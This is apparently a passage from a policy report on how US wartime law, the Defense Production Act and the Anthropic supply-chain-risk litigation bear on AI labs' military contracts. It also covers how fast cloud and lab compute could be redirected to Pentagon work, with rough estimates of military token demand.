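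Katsas's reasoning could also apply to any lab, since all of them train their models to refuse some requests. In a related objection, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that a contractor must now "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." She didn't believe Congress had intended this when it passed a law against threats such as foreign sabotage. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wondered whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills might now count as a risk too.

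On October 13 Anthropic asked the same panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse, saying the case raised no question of broad importance, Foretek (2026) reported in Law360. Such requests rarely succeed, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling improve Anthropic's chances somewhat.

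In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its systems and from contractors' work on them, though contractors may use it elsewhere. The designation stayed in force for the 200 days the appeals court took to decide, and by then most of the classified work had moved to other labs. A lab that refuses the government's terms during a war may eventually win in court, but it can't count on a judge to preserve its place in military systems until then.

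### Did the war take compute or staff from the labs?

The war could have slowed the labs' own research if military requests had taken chips from training runs or if researchers had left their projects to help the Pentagon. The court record and press accounts provide only indirect evidence on this, but it suggests the effect was small.

The use of Claude in Iran probably required none of Anthropic's training chips. Lin found that the company's role on military systems was limited to supplying the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, and classified services have to run on separate hardware. The demand may also have been modest. If Maven had roughly 80,000 users, as CSIS estimated, and each sent 100 requests a day that took the equivalent of one chip for ten seconds, the total would be 80 million chip-seconds a day, or about 930 chips running around the clock. Busy hours might require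 several times as many, still far fewer than a large training run uses. These assumptions are rough, and agents that work for hours on one task would raise the total.

The war's effect on staff is harder to judge. The labs' own engineers, alongside Palantir's, probably did part of the work of adapting ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to classified networks that spring and summer. These would mainly have been engineers who work with customers, so the war could have taken some of a lab's attention without slowing the researchers who design its next model.

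Anthropic's announcement of Mythos on April 7, 38 days after the first strikes, fits this picture but is weak evidence by itself. A lab spends months training and testing a model, so most of the work on Mythos must have been finished before the war. A diversion that began in March would show up in later releases. By September, Maven's users had newer versions of ChatGPT, and Michael was complaining that the leading model changed every month or even every week. New models would probably have come out more slowly if the war had badly slowed the labs, although a delay of a week or two wouldn't be noticeable.

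Anthropic also voluntarily diverted what Lin's ruling calls "substantial resources" to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. It did so at the height of its dispute with the government, apparently because of Mythos's cyber abilities rather than the war.

A war with China could put much more pressure on the labs. The United States chose when to attack Iran, and it already had a suitable model installed for analysts. China could attack American networks, satellites and data centers on a scale that Iran can't match. Finding and repairing vulnerable software across the military, the power grid and the banks might then require large numbers of AI agents running continuously, and people who know the models well. That work would use more of the labs' commercial chips than the Iran war did, because much of it would be unclassified.

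The supply of chips could also fall just as demand rose, since Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and would probably be close to the fighting. After Iran's first strikes, a lab could still expect new chips to arrive on schedule. In a war over Taiwan, the chips already in American data centers might have to last for years, and a lab couldn't soon replace any that were assigned to the military.

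## What could the government legally compel in wartime?

If a lab refused to supply its model in wartime, or supplied it but kept most of its chips for commercial customers, the government's main legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. The Act lets the president require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders. It applies to goods and services that a company already sells, which covers most of what a lab offers. It doesn't let the president assign people to jobs, and whether it can make a lab change a model is an open legal question.

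### The Act and its expiry date

The Defense Production Act now has three parts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal orders and fill them first. Title III offers loans, purchases and subsidies to companies that expand production. Title VII contains definitions and several smaller powers.

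Congress let four titles of the 1950 Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, including those that granted powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. So the president can't use the Act to take over a data center or end a strike at a lab.

Most of the Act is temporary, and Congress has renewed it more than 50 times. The defense bill of December 2025 extended it until September 30, 2026. In early September, President Trump signed a stopgap funding law that extended many expiring programs, including "defense production," according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The Senate's text of the extensions, published in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), sets the new expiration date at December 11, 2026.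 In October, the administration announced that it would spend $150 million under the Act on gasoline and diesel production, as CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

The Act is therefore in force, but Congress must renew it by December 11. In April, the House Financial Services Committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend it to 2031. The bill would also limit Title I orders to public health emergencies and to national emergencies or natural disasters declared by the president. This limit would matter little in a large war, because a president can declare a national emergency on his own authority, but it would matter more in a peacetime dispute with a lab. By August, nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The annual defense bill could also carry an extension, but its prospects were uncertain in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The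 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

The Act has lapsed before, from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

### How a rated order works

The Commerce Department runs the system for Title I orders. Its authority covers "all materials, services, and facilities" that the president hasn't assigned to another department, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The Energy Department has authority over energy, so Commerce could require a data center to put military work first but couldn't order the electricity for it. Commerce also lets other agencies, including the Pentagon, put priority ratings on their own orders for approved programs.

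The Code of Federal Regulations, as of April 2025, sets out the procedure. Commerce changed some of these rules in July 2026, so details may be out of date.

Suppose a war with China has begun, and the Pentagon wants a lab to run AI agents that search the software of military bases and power companies for weaknesses. The work is unclassified and would use 5,000 chips continuously.

1. A Pentagon contracting officer writes an order with a rating, a delivery date, a signature, and a statement that the order is for national defense. The rating combines a priority level, DO or DX, with the code of an approved program, such as A7 for electronic and communications equipment. The date must be specific, and "as soon as possible" doesn't count.
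2. The lab must accept or reject the order in writing within 15 working days if it has a DO rating, or 10 if it has a DX rating.
3. If the lab accepts, it must schedule its work to meet the date. A DO order takes precedence over every unrated order, and a DX order takes precedence over DO orders too.
4. If the lab rents chips or buys other services to fill the order, it must put the same rating on its own orders to those suppliers, who must pass it on to theirs.

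The lab can't charge the Pentagon more than it charges for a comparable unrated order, or impose different terms. Commercial customers lose service only if the lab can't otherwise meet the Pentagon's delivery date. A lab with 5,000 idle chips could fill the order without affecting other customers, but one running at full capacity would have to slow responses, tighten usage limits or postpone a customer's project. The Act protects complying companies from lawsuits over the resulting delays, and that protection doesn't expire with the rest of the Act.

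An order for emergency preparedness can require an answer much sooner, in as little as six hours if a disaster or other hazard has occurred, or 12 hours if one is imminent. An attack on American power stations might qualify, but a war fought entirely abroad probably wouldn't.

The Pentagon may not order more than it needs or demand delivery earlier than it needs, so it couldn't reserve 50,000 chips simply in case a war got worse. Orders for plant expansion or production equipment generally need special permission, so the Pentagon could use an ordinary rated order to get existing chips but generally not a new data center.

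Willfully violating the Act is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

### When can a lab refuse?

The regulations list several grounds for rejecting a rated order, most of which weaken once a lab has a Pentagon contract. All of them apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the government can override them in a particular case, within the limits of the Act.

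A lab must reject an order if it can't deliver by the requested date, but it must then offer the earliest date it can meet. Conflicting commercial work is not an excuse. A lab already running a model on a classified network would have to offer an early date, while one that had never done so could honestly offer a date many months away. An existing contract therefore affects this ground for rejection mainly by leading the lab to install a model on a classified network.

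A lab may also refuse a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". A usage policy that applies to every customer looks like a regular term, so a lab with no military customers could argue that the Pentagon must accept its ban on weapons work. The argument is weaker for a lab that makes exceptions, as OpenAI does case by case. A lab that has agreed to "any lawful use" has almost no argument, because those are now its terms for this customer. A contract with written limits, like the one Anthropic wanted, would give the lab evidence that the limits are a normal condition of sale.

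A lab can refuse an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. Every major lab sells answers from its models, so none could refuse the agents in the example on this ground. A lab that sells only answers could refuse to rent out bare chips, but Google couldn't, since Google Cloud rents chips to anyone. A lab with no defense business could also decline to build a special military model, but a lab that had already built one under contract would find it hard to refuse on this ground.

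The ground for refusing a rated order that is most relevant to training applies when a supplier makes or acquires an item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. If the supplier has sold some in that time, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share of its production that it sold, whichever is greater.

Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 60,000 for training and 40,000 to serve customers. If the item is chip time, the lab has sold 40% of it and must accept rated orders for up to 40,000 chips. The Pentagon's request for 5,000 is well within that limit. If the lab doubled its fleet and put every new chip into training, the government could claim that the 40% share still applied, which would raise the limit to 80,000. The lab would reply that it has sold only its models' answers, never time on its training chips. But the government could then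 order answers and leave the lab to decide which chips to move from other work to deliver them.

A Pentagon contract also weakens this ground if the lab used its research machines for the work. A lab that adapted a model for the military on its training cluster last year could no longer say that it used the cluster only for its own purposes.

Finally, a lab can turn down a buyer that makes the same item, unless the buyer is the US government. If Amazon needed Claude to fill a rated order, for example, Anthropic might refuse on the grounds that Amazon makes its own language models.

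Because ratings pass down the supply chain, they could also reach labs that work through integrators. If the Pentagon put a rating on Palantir's Maven contract, Palantir would have to put the same rating on its orders for the models inside Maven. The lab would then be legally required to put those orders first, even if it had never signed anything with the Pentagon.

### Allocation orders

Title I also gives Commerce a blunter power to allocate a scarce material across a whole market. Commerce used it in the summer of 2026 for black mass (shredded battery material) and for tungsten waste and scrap. On July 30, the president found that certain recoverable minerals were scarce and essential to national defense. From August 27, American sellers of these materials had to allocate all monthly sales to buyers in the United States unless Commerce granted an exception, according to Baker McKenzie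 (2026). The order runs for a year, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Restricts Exports of Black Mass, Tungsten Waste and Scrap* (2026).

That took 28 days from finding to binding rule and required no prior contract with any seller. Commerce could try the same with compute, for example by requiring every large cloud company to set aside 10% of its AI chips for defense. The president would have to find that chips were scarce and that defense needs couldn't otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for Title I generally, but the Act's text ties it to controlling a material's distribution in the civilian market, and the Pentagon places ordinary rated orders without it. In a war over Taiwan, a president could easily make this finding for chips.

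Compute would be much harder to allocate than scrap metal. A seller of tungsten waste can easily tell an American buyer from a foreign one, but officials allocating compute would have to decide which kinds of chip counted, whether a cluster linked together for training could be split up, and what to do with existing customers.

### Why people are different

The Act excludes "contracts of employment" from the orders that the president can force a company or person to accept. The regulations repeat the exclusion in their rules for suppliers, who must use rated orders to obtain services "other than contracts of employment". So the Pentagon can't send a researcher a rated order to work for the Army, and a lab with a rated contract can't use the rating to hire her away from a competitor.

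The exclusion doesn't protect a lab's staff from all the effects of an order, because a lab that accepts an order for a service has to assign employees to the work. If the lab regularly sells the help of forward-deployed engineers, the Pentagon could order that service, and the lab would choose whom to send under their existing job contracts. An engineer who objected could ask for a different assignment or resign, and the Act gives the government no way to stop her.

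The exclusion therefore matters more for retraining a model than for running one. Running a finished model on more chips requires few people, so a handful of resignations wouldn't stop it. Retraining depends on a small number of specialists, and the order would fail if enough of them left. A lab that had never sold engineering help could also argue that this is a service it doesn't perform.

### Voluntary agreements, older laws and the draft

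Title VII of the Act provides for voluntary agreements, under which competitors can plan production together with government approval and some protection from antitrust law. In a war, labs might use one to share spare chips or divide up urgent security work, which they might otherwise be afraid to discuss. These agreements take time to set up. The government announced one for medical supplies in August 2020, about five months after the pandemic emergency began. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) noted that the part of the Act that authorizes them doesn't expire. Title VII also allows a volunteer reserve of industry executives who would serve in government during an emergency.

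If Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse, the president would still have section 18 of the Selective Service Act, codified at 50 U.S.C. 3816. It lets him order articles or materials for the armed forces from any company able to produce them, if Congress has authorized the purchase. The order takes precedence over the company's other work. If the company refuses, the president can take possession of its plant and run it, a power no longer in the Defense Production Act.

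The first President Bush delegated the priorities powers in this law and related ones to his officials on January 8, 1991, during the 1990–91 lapse and about a week before American bombing of Iraq began. That suggests a lapse in December 2026 wouldn't stop the Pentagon from putting urgent military orders first. But section 18 applies more clearly to factories than to labs. Chips and servers are clearly articles, a file of model weights might be, and an online service that answers questions probably isn't. A court would also have to decide whether a data center counts as a facility that produces articles.

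The government could draft people directly, but not quickly, because the president's authority to do so ended in 1973 and Congress would have to pass a new law to restore it. Men must still register from age 18 until they turn 26, but many experienced researchers are older than that. A drafted researcher would bring knowledge of machine learning to the armed forces, but not the lab's code, computers or colleagues.

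### Could the Act force changes to a model?

Hegseth's February 2026 threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic never reached a court, because the government designated the company a supply chain risk instead. Amodei called the two measures contradictory, since the designation treated Claude as a security risk and the Act would have treated it as essential to national security.

The threat could have meant that the Pentagon would demand either the existing model without the contract terms or a retrained model that refused less. The legal arguments for the first demand are much stronger.

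Lifting the contract terms would have required almost no work from Anthropic. Claude Gov was already on military networks, and Judge Lin later found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits there. The government could argue that it was buying an existing product and that a supplier, such as a truck maker filling a rated order, can't decide how the military uses what it buys.

Anthropic could answer that its limits were regular terms of sale, and that the regulations let a company refuse a buyer who won't accept them. It could also argue that Title I governs the order in which a company fills its contracts. The Act says that the president may require companies to accept orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority", which suggests that he can put the Pentagon's orders first but can't change what a company sells. The government would reply that "terms of sale or payment"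 means things like price and credit, and that Anthropic had already waived most of its usage rules for the Pentagon. Commerce could also issue a directive overriding this ground for refusal. The government would probably have had the better case, though not an overwhelming one.

A demand for retraining would be a bigger step. The government would point out that manufacturers have always built to military specifications. Anthropic made Claude Gov, and OpenAI's contract covers "Mission Models" for national security, so customizing a model looks like a service that labs already perform. The Act's broad language also lets the president allocate services and facilities on the conditions he thinks necessary.

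Anthropic could counter that a Claude trained to help with mass surveillance is a product it has never sold. Congress dealt with new products and new capacity mainly in Title III, which lets the government pay companies but not compel them. An order to write new software might also violate the First Amendment, since some courts have treated computer code as speech, and training a model to accept or refuse requests involves judgments about what it should say. The government could respond that a private tool for intelligence analysts isn't a public statement of Anthropic's views.

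The closest precedent, a 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple, left the question unsettled. The FBI obtained a court order under a different law, the All Writs Act of 1789, requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple objected that the order was burdensome and compelled speech. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case before any appeals court could rule.

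Even a valid order might not produce a useful model. A lab could comply slowly, its specialists could resign, and officials would struggle to tell whether the lab had retrained a model badly on purpose. The government had also said it feared sabotage by Anthropic, so it would have been odd to ask the company to rebuild the model under protest.

War would improve the government's chances in court, as the conflict with Iran did in Anthropic's case. The Defense Production Act also exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on reviewing agency actions. A lab would therefore have to show that an order exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution, and it would probably have to comply until it won.

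The labs' existing contracts matter more to this dispute than to any other question about the Act. If a lab has already sold the Pentagon a model with few refusals, officials can order more of it as an existing product. The disputed wording in OpenAI's contract therefore has some importance beyond the contract itself.

### Two routes to the same chips

The Pentagon could get the 5,000 chips in the example from a lab with a current agreement or from one it has never dealt with. Of the times below, only the deadlines for the lab's reply are set by regulation, and the rest are rough estimates.

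| Step | Lab with a live agreement | Lab with no contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the order | One to five days to draft an amendment or add a rating | One to two weeks to settle the program, price and full terms |
| Get the lab's answer | Same day if the lab agrees, otherwise up to 15 working days for a large change | Up to 10 working days for DX or 15 for DO |
| Resolve objections | Few left if the contract allows any lawful use | Two weeks or more if Commerce has to rule on usage limits |
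| Begin unclassified work | Within a few days to four weeks | Within three to eight weeks |
| Begin classified work | Soon, if the model is installed and has spare classified chips | Many months, unless a cleared company hosts the model |

A rating added to an existing order takes effect on the day the lab receives the change. But if an amendment to a rated order significantly alters the lab's schedule, it counts as a new order, and the lab gets the full time to reply. The lab can skip the reply period by agreeing to the change.

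A lack of funds could delay both routes. At $3 per chip-hour, 5,000 chips cost $360,000 a day. A lab's $200 million contract ceiling would cover about 18 months of that, but the roughly $2 million that the Pentagon first committed to each lab would last less than six days. The Pentagon would need new funds to sustain a large order, with or without an existing contract.

For unclassified work, an existing agreement probably saves two to six weeks. That could matter at the start of a cyber conflict, when attackers move within hours, but it is a small advantage in a war lasting a year. The advantage shrinks further if the lab agrees to help, because the Pentagon can then sign a new contract with it without using the Act.

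The government could also obtain computing power without going through the labs, which rent much of theirs from cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already have agreements with the Pentagon, which could give one of them a rated order for chips. The cloud company would have to fill that order before its unrated contracts, including any with a lab, so a lab could lose part of a training cluster without receiving an order itself. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic's products would not protect Anthropic, since the order would be for the cloud company's machines. Taking computing power from Meta would be harder, because it has built data centers mainly for its own products and has a stronger claim that the chips are for its own use.

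Chips from a cloud company would not come with a lab's model, so the Pentagon would still need a license from a lab, or a good enough open model, to run the agents in the example.

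## How quickly could lab compute move to military work?

A cloud company can switch an ordinary AI chip to different work within hours by stopping its current job, loading another model's weights and sending it new requests. The data center's owner controls this process, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from other companies. Classified work also requires a building and network that the military has already approved. Defense ties can therefore speed up the move only by changing where a lab's models run, what is already approved, or how much capacity is reserved for the military.

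### Who controls the chips

A few large companies own most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It estimates that Google has the most, with roughly a quarter of the world total. That is equivalent to about 5 million H100s, an NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a common unit.

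Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five main labs together probably used less than half. If Google's 5 million H100s are a quarter of the total, the world has about 20 million, and OpenAI used the equivalent of 2 to 3 million. The 5,000 chips the Pentagon ordered in the previous section's example would be about 0.2% of OpenAI's compute.

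| Lab | Main source of compute | Who could reassign the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centers, plus some capacity rented from SpaceX | Google |
| xAI | SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center | SpaceX |
| Meta | Its own data centers, plus some capacity rented from Google and the cloud company CoreWeave | Meta |
| OpenAI | Rented from large cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle | The cloud companies, or OpenAI within what it rents |
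| Anthropic | Rented from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | The owners, or Anthropic within what it rents |

OpenAI and Anthropic are renting more compute each year. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Capacity reports that Anthropic has secured up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, with nearly 1 gigawatt due by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip designer Broadcom starting in 2027. Epoch AI notes that both labs are also interested in owning some of their compute. Their dependence on cloud companies may therefore shrink.

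One of Anthropic's deals suggests how fast a large block of chips can move to a new user. In May 2026, SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic the entire Colossus 1 data center, while xAI continued to run on Colossus 2, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). The deal covered more than 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs, more than 44 times the Pentagon's 5,000 chips, and Anthropic expected access "within the month", according to the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. Both companies wanted the deal, and neither needed a security approval from the military. An unclassified military request could probably move as fast if the owner cooperated.

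Four of the companies that rent computing capacity to Anthropic (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX) signed the Pentagon's May agreements for classified networks, and the government could place a rated order for chips with any of them.

SpaceX and Google would then face a conflict of interest, because both rent chips to Anthropic and train models that compete with Anthropic's. If the Pentagon asked SpaceX for 5,000 chips, SpaceX could take them from Colossus 2 and slow its own work on Grok, or take about 2% of Colossus 1 from Anthropic. The lease presumably discourages SpaceX from taking Anthropic's chips, but the Defense Production Act protects companies that break other contracts to fill a rated order.

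Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that customers can also reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A military unit could buy more usage through such a service, and the cloud company would supply the chips. The lab's role would be limited to its usage policy and its contractual obligations to the cloud company.

### Approved clouds and their capacity

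The order in which the labs reached military users suggests that access to an approved cloud matters more than owning chips. Anthropic rents its chips but reached classified networks early because Palantir already ran an accredited environment on Amazon's cloud. Google, which owned its model, its chips and a cloud that already served the government, put Gemini on GenAI.mil in December 2025, five months after its Pentagon contract. SpaceX also owns its chips, but Grok didn't arrive until August 31, 2026, the same day as ChatGPT. Both arrived more than 13 months after their companies' first Pentagon contracts. With so few cases, differences in demand or in contract negotiations could also explain the order.

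Amazon has run clouds for classified work longer than its rivals. It opened its first region for sensitive government data in 2011 and a region for top secret data in 2014, which it calls the first commercial cloud cut off from outside networks and accredited for classified work. It added a region for secret data in 2017 and has since opened a second region at each of the three levels. Microsoft also has secret and top secret clouds, where it planned to install Palantir's software. On May 1, Oracle (2026) announced its own agreement to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

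None of these companies has said how many AI chips its classified regions hold. The only public capacity figure is for an expansion that Amazon announced in November 2025. Amazon said it would spend up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026.

Colossus 1 draws a little over 300 megawatts for a little over 220,000 GPUs, or about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 1.3 gigawatts would power about 950,000 GPUs. The real number would probably be lower because newer chips use more electricity, though each also does more work.

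The military couldn't count on all of Amazon's planned government capacity. Amazon is dividing it among its top secret, secret and unclassified government regions but hasn't published the shares, and intelligence agencies and civilian departments will use it too. Amazon also hasn't given a completion date. Projects this large usually take more than a year to build, so most of the capacity probably wouldn't be ready for a war in early 2027.

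The expansion could eventually make a large difference to classified work. In the first months of a war, however, the separation rule at Level 6 would limit that work to the chips already inside the classified regions. If those ran out, the Pentagon could ask other government users to free up capacity, move hardware into a classified facility with spare power and cooling, or wait for new construction. Moving hardware would take weeks or months.

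In a short section on compute in Hegseth's January strategy, the Department of War commits "substantial resources" to expanding its access to AI infrastructure and plans technical standards for new secure data centers. Hegseth set no targets for chips or electricity and gave no dates. The May agreements add no public numbers either. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026), some of the eight companies were already on contract when the Pentagon announced the agreements, and others were still settling the details. The Pentagon didn't say when the models would be available or how much it was paying.

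Of the projects on the public record, Amazon's expansion therefore comes closest to capacity reserved for a war, but Amazon is building it for ordinary government customers.

### How long approval takes

Before 2026, a new AI supplier could expect to wait at least 18 months for approval to handle secret data. Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that, according to newer suppliers, the wait had fallen to less than three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. A lab with no defense ties could then, in principle, sign a contract after a war began and be running on secret networks within three months, which would remove most of the advantage of an early start.

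The three-month figure probably originated as a forecast. In April, Federal Times (2026) reported that the military had told the start-up EdgeRunner AI that it could reach Level 6 within three months. Its chief executive, Tyler Saltsman, called this remarkable because the process normally takes 18 months or longer. Neither article names a company that had completed the process within three months.

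ChatGPT went live on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, nearly seven months after the plan to add it became public. The plan was public by February 9, 2026, and the launch came on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). That was about eight weeks later than the "early July" date OpenAI expected in June (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributed the wait to months of security testing. GenAI.mil holds only unclassified data, which should be easier to approve than secret data.

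For a lab without defense ties, the step that matters most is the first installation of its model, which took nearly seven months for ChatGPT, although a Pentagon official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The strategy's 30-day goal, which the Department of War made a main criterion for buying future models, applies to updates, which should be faster than a new supplier's first installation.

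If Michael's account of Maven's switch is right, OpenAI's models were in use for classified intelligence work before office staff could use ChatGPT for unclassified tasks such as filling out travel forms. Palantir's environment was already accredited, so the new models only had to pass their own checks, and the Pentagon urgently needed to replace Claude. GenAI.mil already had Gemini, so the delay in adding ChatGPT had little effect on its users.

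Pressure can also speed up the paperwork. EdgeRunner had waited more than a year for a contract with the Space Force, then signed one within weeks of the Anthropic dispute becoming public. Saltsman told Federal Times that he couldn't prove the dispute was the cause. In a large war, officials would have even more reason to hurry, and they have the authority. The January strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth has said that slow security approvals now count as operational risks, according to Air University.

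A lab without Pentagon ties could also move faster by paying for outside help, and the more of these services exist, the less it needs its own history with the Pentagon. Second Front, which helps technology companies meet the requirements for secure Pentagon networks, told Federal Times that demand had risen sharply since the dispute. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded the AI platform Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that the market for helping the government use AI securely was worth about $2 billion.

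Permanent reform has been slower. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to accept one another's security approvals, a practice called reciprocity, so that a company wouldn't have to repeat the process for each part of the military. On October 27, Michael asked an advisory board to study whether a common approval was feasible for commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*, the board will also look at requirements for buildings, computing infrastructure, and how suppliers get network access and accounts. The board has up to 12 months, so it may not answer until November 2027.

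These cases suggest that installing a new lab's model on a classified network took two to seven months in 2026 if an approved company hosted it, and possibly much longer if the lab had to build its own environment. A determined wartime government might halve those times. Labs already on the networks wouldn't have to wait for a first approval, which is the clearest way their defense partnerships would speed the move of compute to military work.

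Anthropic has kept part of this benefit despite the ban. On October 27, it announced a General Services Administration deal that gives civilian agencies a 40% discount on Claude, including in environments authorized for sensitive unclassified work, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic says about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude. If the Pentagon lifted the designation during a war, Anthropic could resume unclassified service sooner than a lab that had never worked with the government could start it, though Anthropic would still need the Pentagon's own approval.

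### How much compute would the military need?

Peacetime demand has been tiny compared with what the labs can supply. An estimate for GenAI.mil needs three numbers:

- **Prompts:** The Pentagon counted "tens of millions" in the first five months. The estimate uses 50 million.
- **Length:** A token is a piece of a word, and models process text one token at a time. The estimate assumes 5,000 tokens per prompt, including any attached document and the answer.
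- **Throughput:** In October 2025, OpenAI said that developers were sending 6 billion tokens a minute through its API, the service that lets other software use its models. That figure leaves out ChatGPT itself.

Fifty million prompts of 5,000 tokens each total 250 billion tokens. At 6 billion tokens a minute, OpenAI's API would process them in about 42 minutes. Spread over the five months, they would use about 0.02% of the API's throughput. GenAI.mil ran on Google's models at the time, so OpenAI's figure is only a rough comparison.

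The result holds even if the assumptions are badly off. With 90 million prompts of 20,000 tokens each, the total would be 1.8 trillion tokens, or five hours of the API's throughput. Use has since grown, reaching almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). But even if all three million people in the department sent 20 prompts of 5,000 tokens every day, they would use 300 billion tokens a day, about 3.5% of what the API could process in that time. Office chat is therefore very unlikely to take chips away from training.

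Suppose an agent guards a military network against intruders around the clock. Every two minutes, its software sends the model 20,000 tokens of recent network records and the agent's earlier notes, because the model retains nothing between requests. The model replies with a few hundred tokens on whether anything looks suspicious and what to check next. The agent uses about 10,000 tokens a minute.

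Ten percent of 6 billion tokens a minute is 600 million. How many agents that would support depends on how hard each one works:

| Type of agent (assumed) | Steps, at 20,000 tokens each | Tokens per minute | Agents that would use 10% of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks alerts from time to time | One every 10 minutes | 2,000 | 300,000 |
| Watches a network continuously | One every 2 minutes | 10,000 | 60,000 |
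| Searches software for weaknesses | Five a minute | 100,000 | 6,000 |

Sixty thousand agents monitoring networks would be one for every 50 people in the department. In seven hours, their token use would equal the estimated five-month total for GenAI.mil's users.

Most of the hundreds of thousands of agents already on GenAI.mil presumably run only when someone prompts them. If 300,000 of them ran all day, even at the lowest rate in the table, they would use a tenth of the API's throughput.

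The estimate uses a year-old figure from OpenAI. If throughput has since grown as fast as the company's compute budget, the number of agents in each row would triple. Labs also store text that an agent sends repeatedly, so processing it again takes much less compute, and a token count can exaggerate the number of chips an agent needs. A tenth of the API's throughput takes less than a tenth of OpenAI's chips, because ChatGPT and training use many of them.

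The table also applies only to unclassified work, such as protecting power companies or ordinary military networks. Agents reading secret intelligence would have to run on chips in the classified regions. A secret region with a few thousand AI chips might be unable to run six thousand of the most compute-intensive agents, even though they might be a small load for OpenAI.

### Would military demand reach the training chips?

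The labs' defense partnerships may let the military run finished models on separate hardware without disrupting the labs' training. Or they may set up the accounts, software and approvals through which the military would make much larger wartime demands, which would eventually compete with training for compute.

Most evidence so far is consistent with the view that the labs' defense partnerships don't take compute from training. The military's models run mainly in government clouds. Military demand is small, and the war with Iran seems to have needed only modest capacity. More than half of the world's AI chips are probably used for work outside the five labs, so the Pentagon could look for unclassified capacity elsewhere first.

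When demand suddenly exceeded Anthropic's supply of compute in the spring of 2026, the company limited how much customers could use Claude and rented Colossus 1. It didn't say that it took chips from training. Axios reported that Amodei blamed the "difficulties with compute" on revenue and usage, which had grown at an 80-fold annualized rate in the first quarter, when the company had planned for 10-fold. A lab facing a sudden military demand would probably also limit customers and rent compute before taking chips from training, because customers put up with limits for a while and a delayed model could make the lab fall behind its rivals.

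But low use today is weak evidence of wartime use, because GenAI.mil still restricts what people can do with it. In September one official told Vincent that the portal had no API access, so other software couldn't send it requests automatically and people had to type them. If the Pentagon opened an API, a single program could send more requests in a day than thousands of clerks. Hegseth's strategy also calls for GenAI.mil to reach all three million personnel "at all classification levels", so the Pentagon plans to remove much of the restriction anyway.

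Renting more chips also depends on someone having spare capacity. A war over Taiwan could stop new supply within weeks, while every company was looking for chips. The labs could then serve the military's AI agents only by cutting commercial service or postponing training. Postponing training might be easier, since nobody outside the lab would notice for months. The labs would face this choice sooner because the military already has accounts and software, so its demand could grow as fast as people could start new agents.

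In a war on the scale of the one with Iran, the labs' defense partnerships probably let the military use their models without taking compute from training. Military demand for compute would likely be larger in a long war with China, but the Pentagon's fastest way to get more chips would probably be through the cloud companies. The labs' partnerships would matter mainly because they make that demand easier to create.

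The most direct evidence on this question would be the text of the May agreements, which Warren asked the Pentagon to provide by July 20. If a lab has promised a specific number of chips or tokens in an emergency, or agreed to put military requests ahead of its own research, the military has a greater claim on its compute than the public record shows. A clause that promises only a working copy of each model would suggest that it does not.

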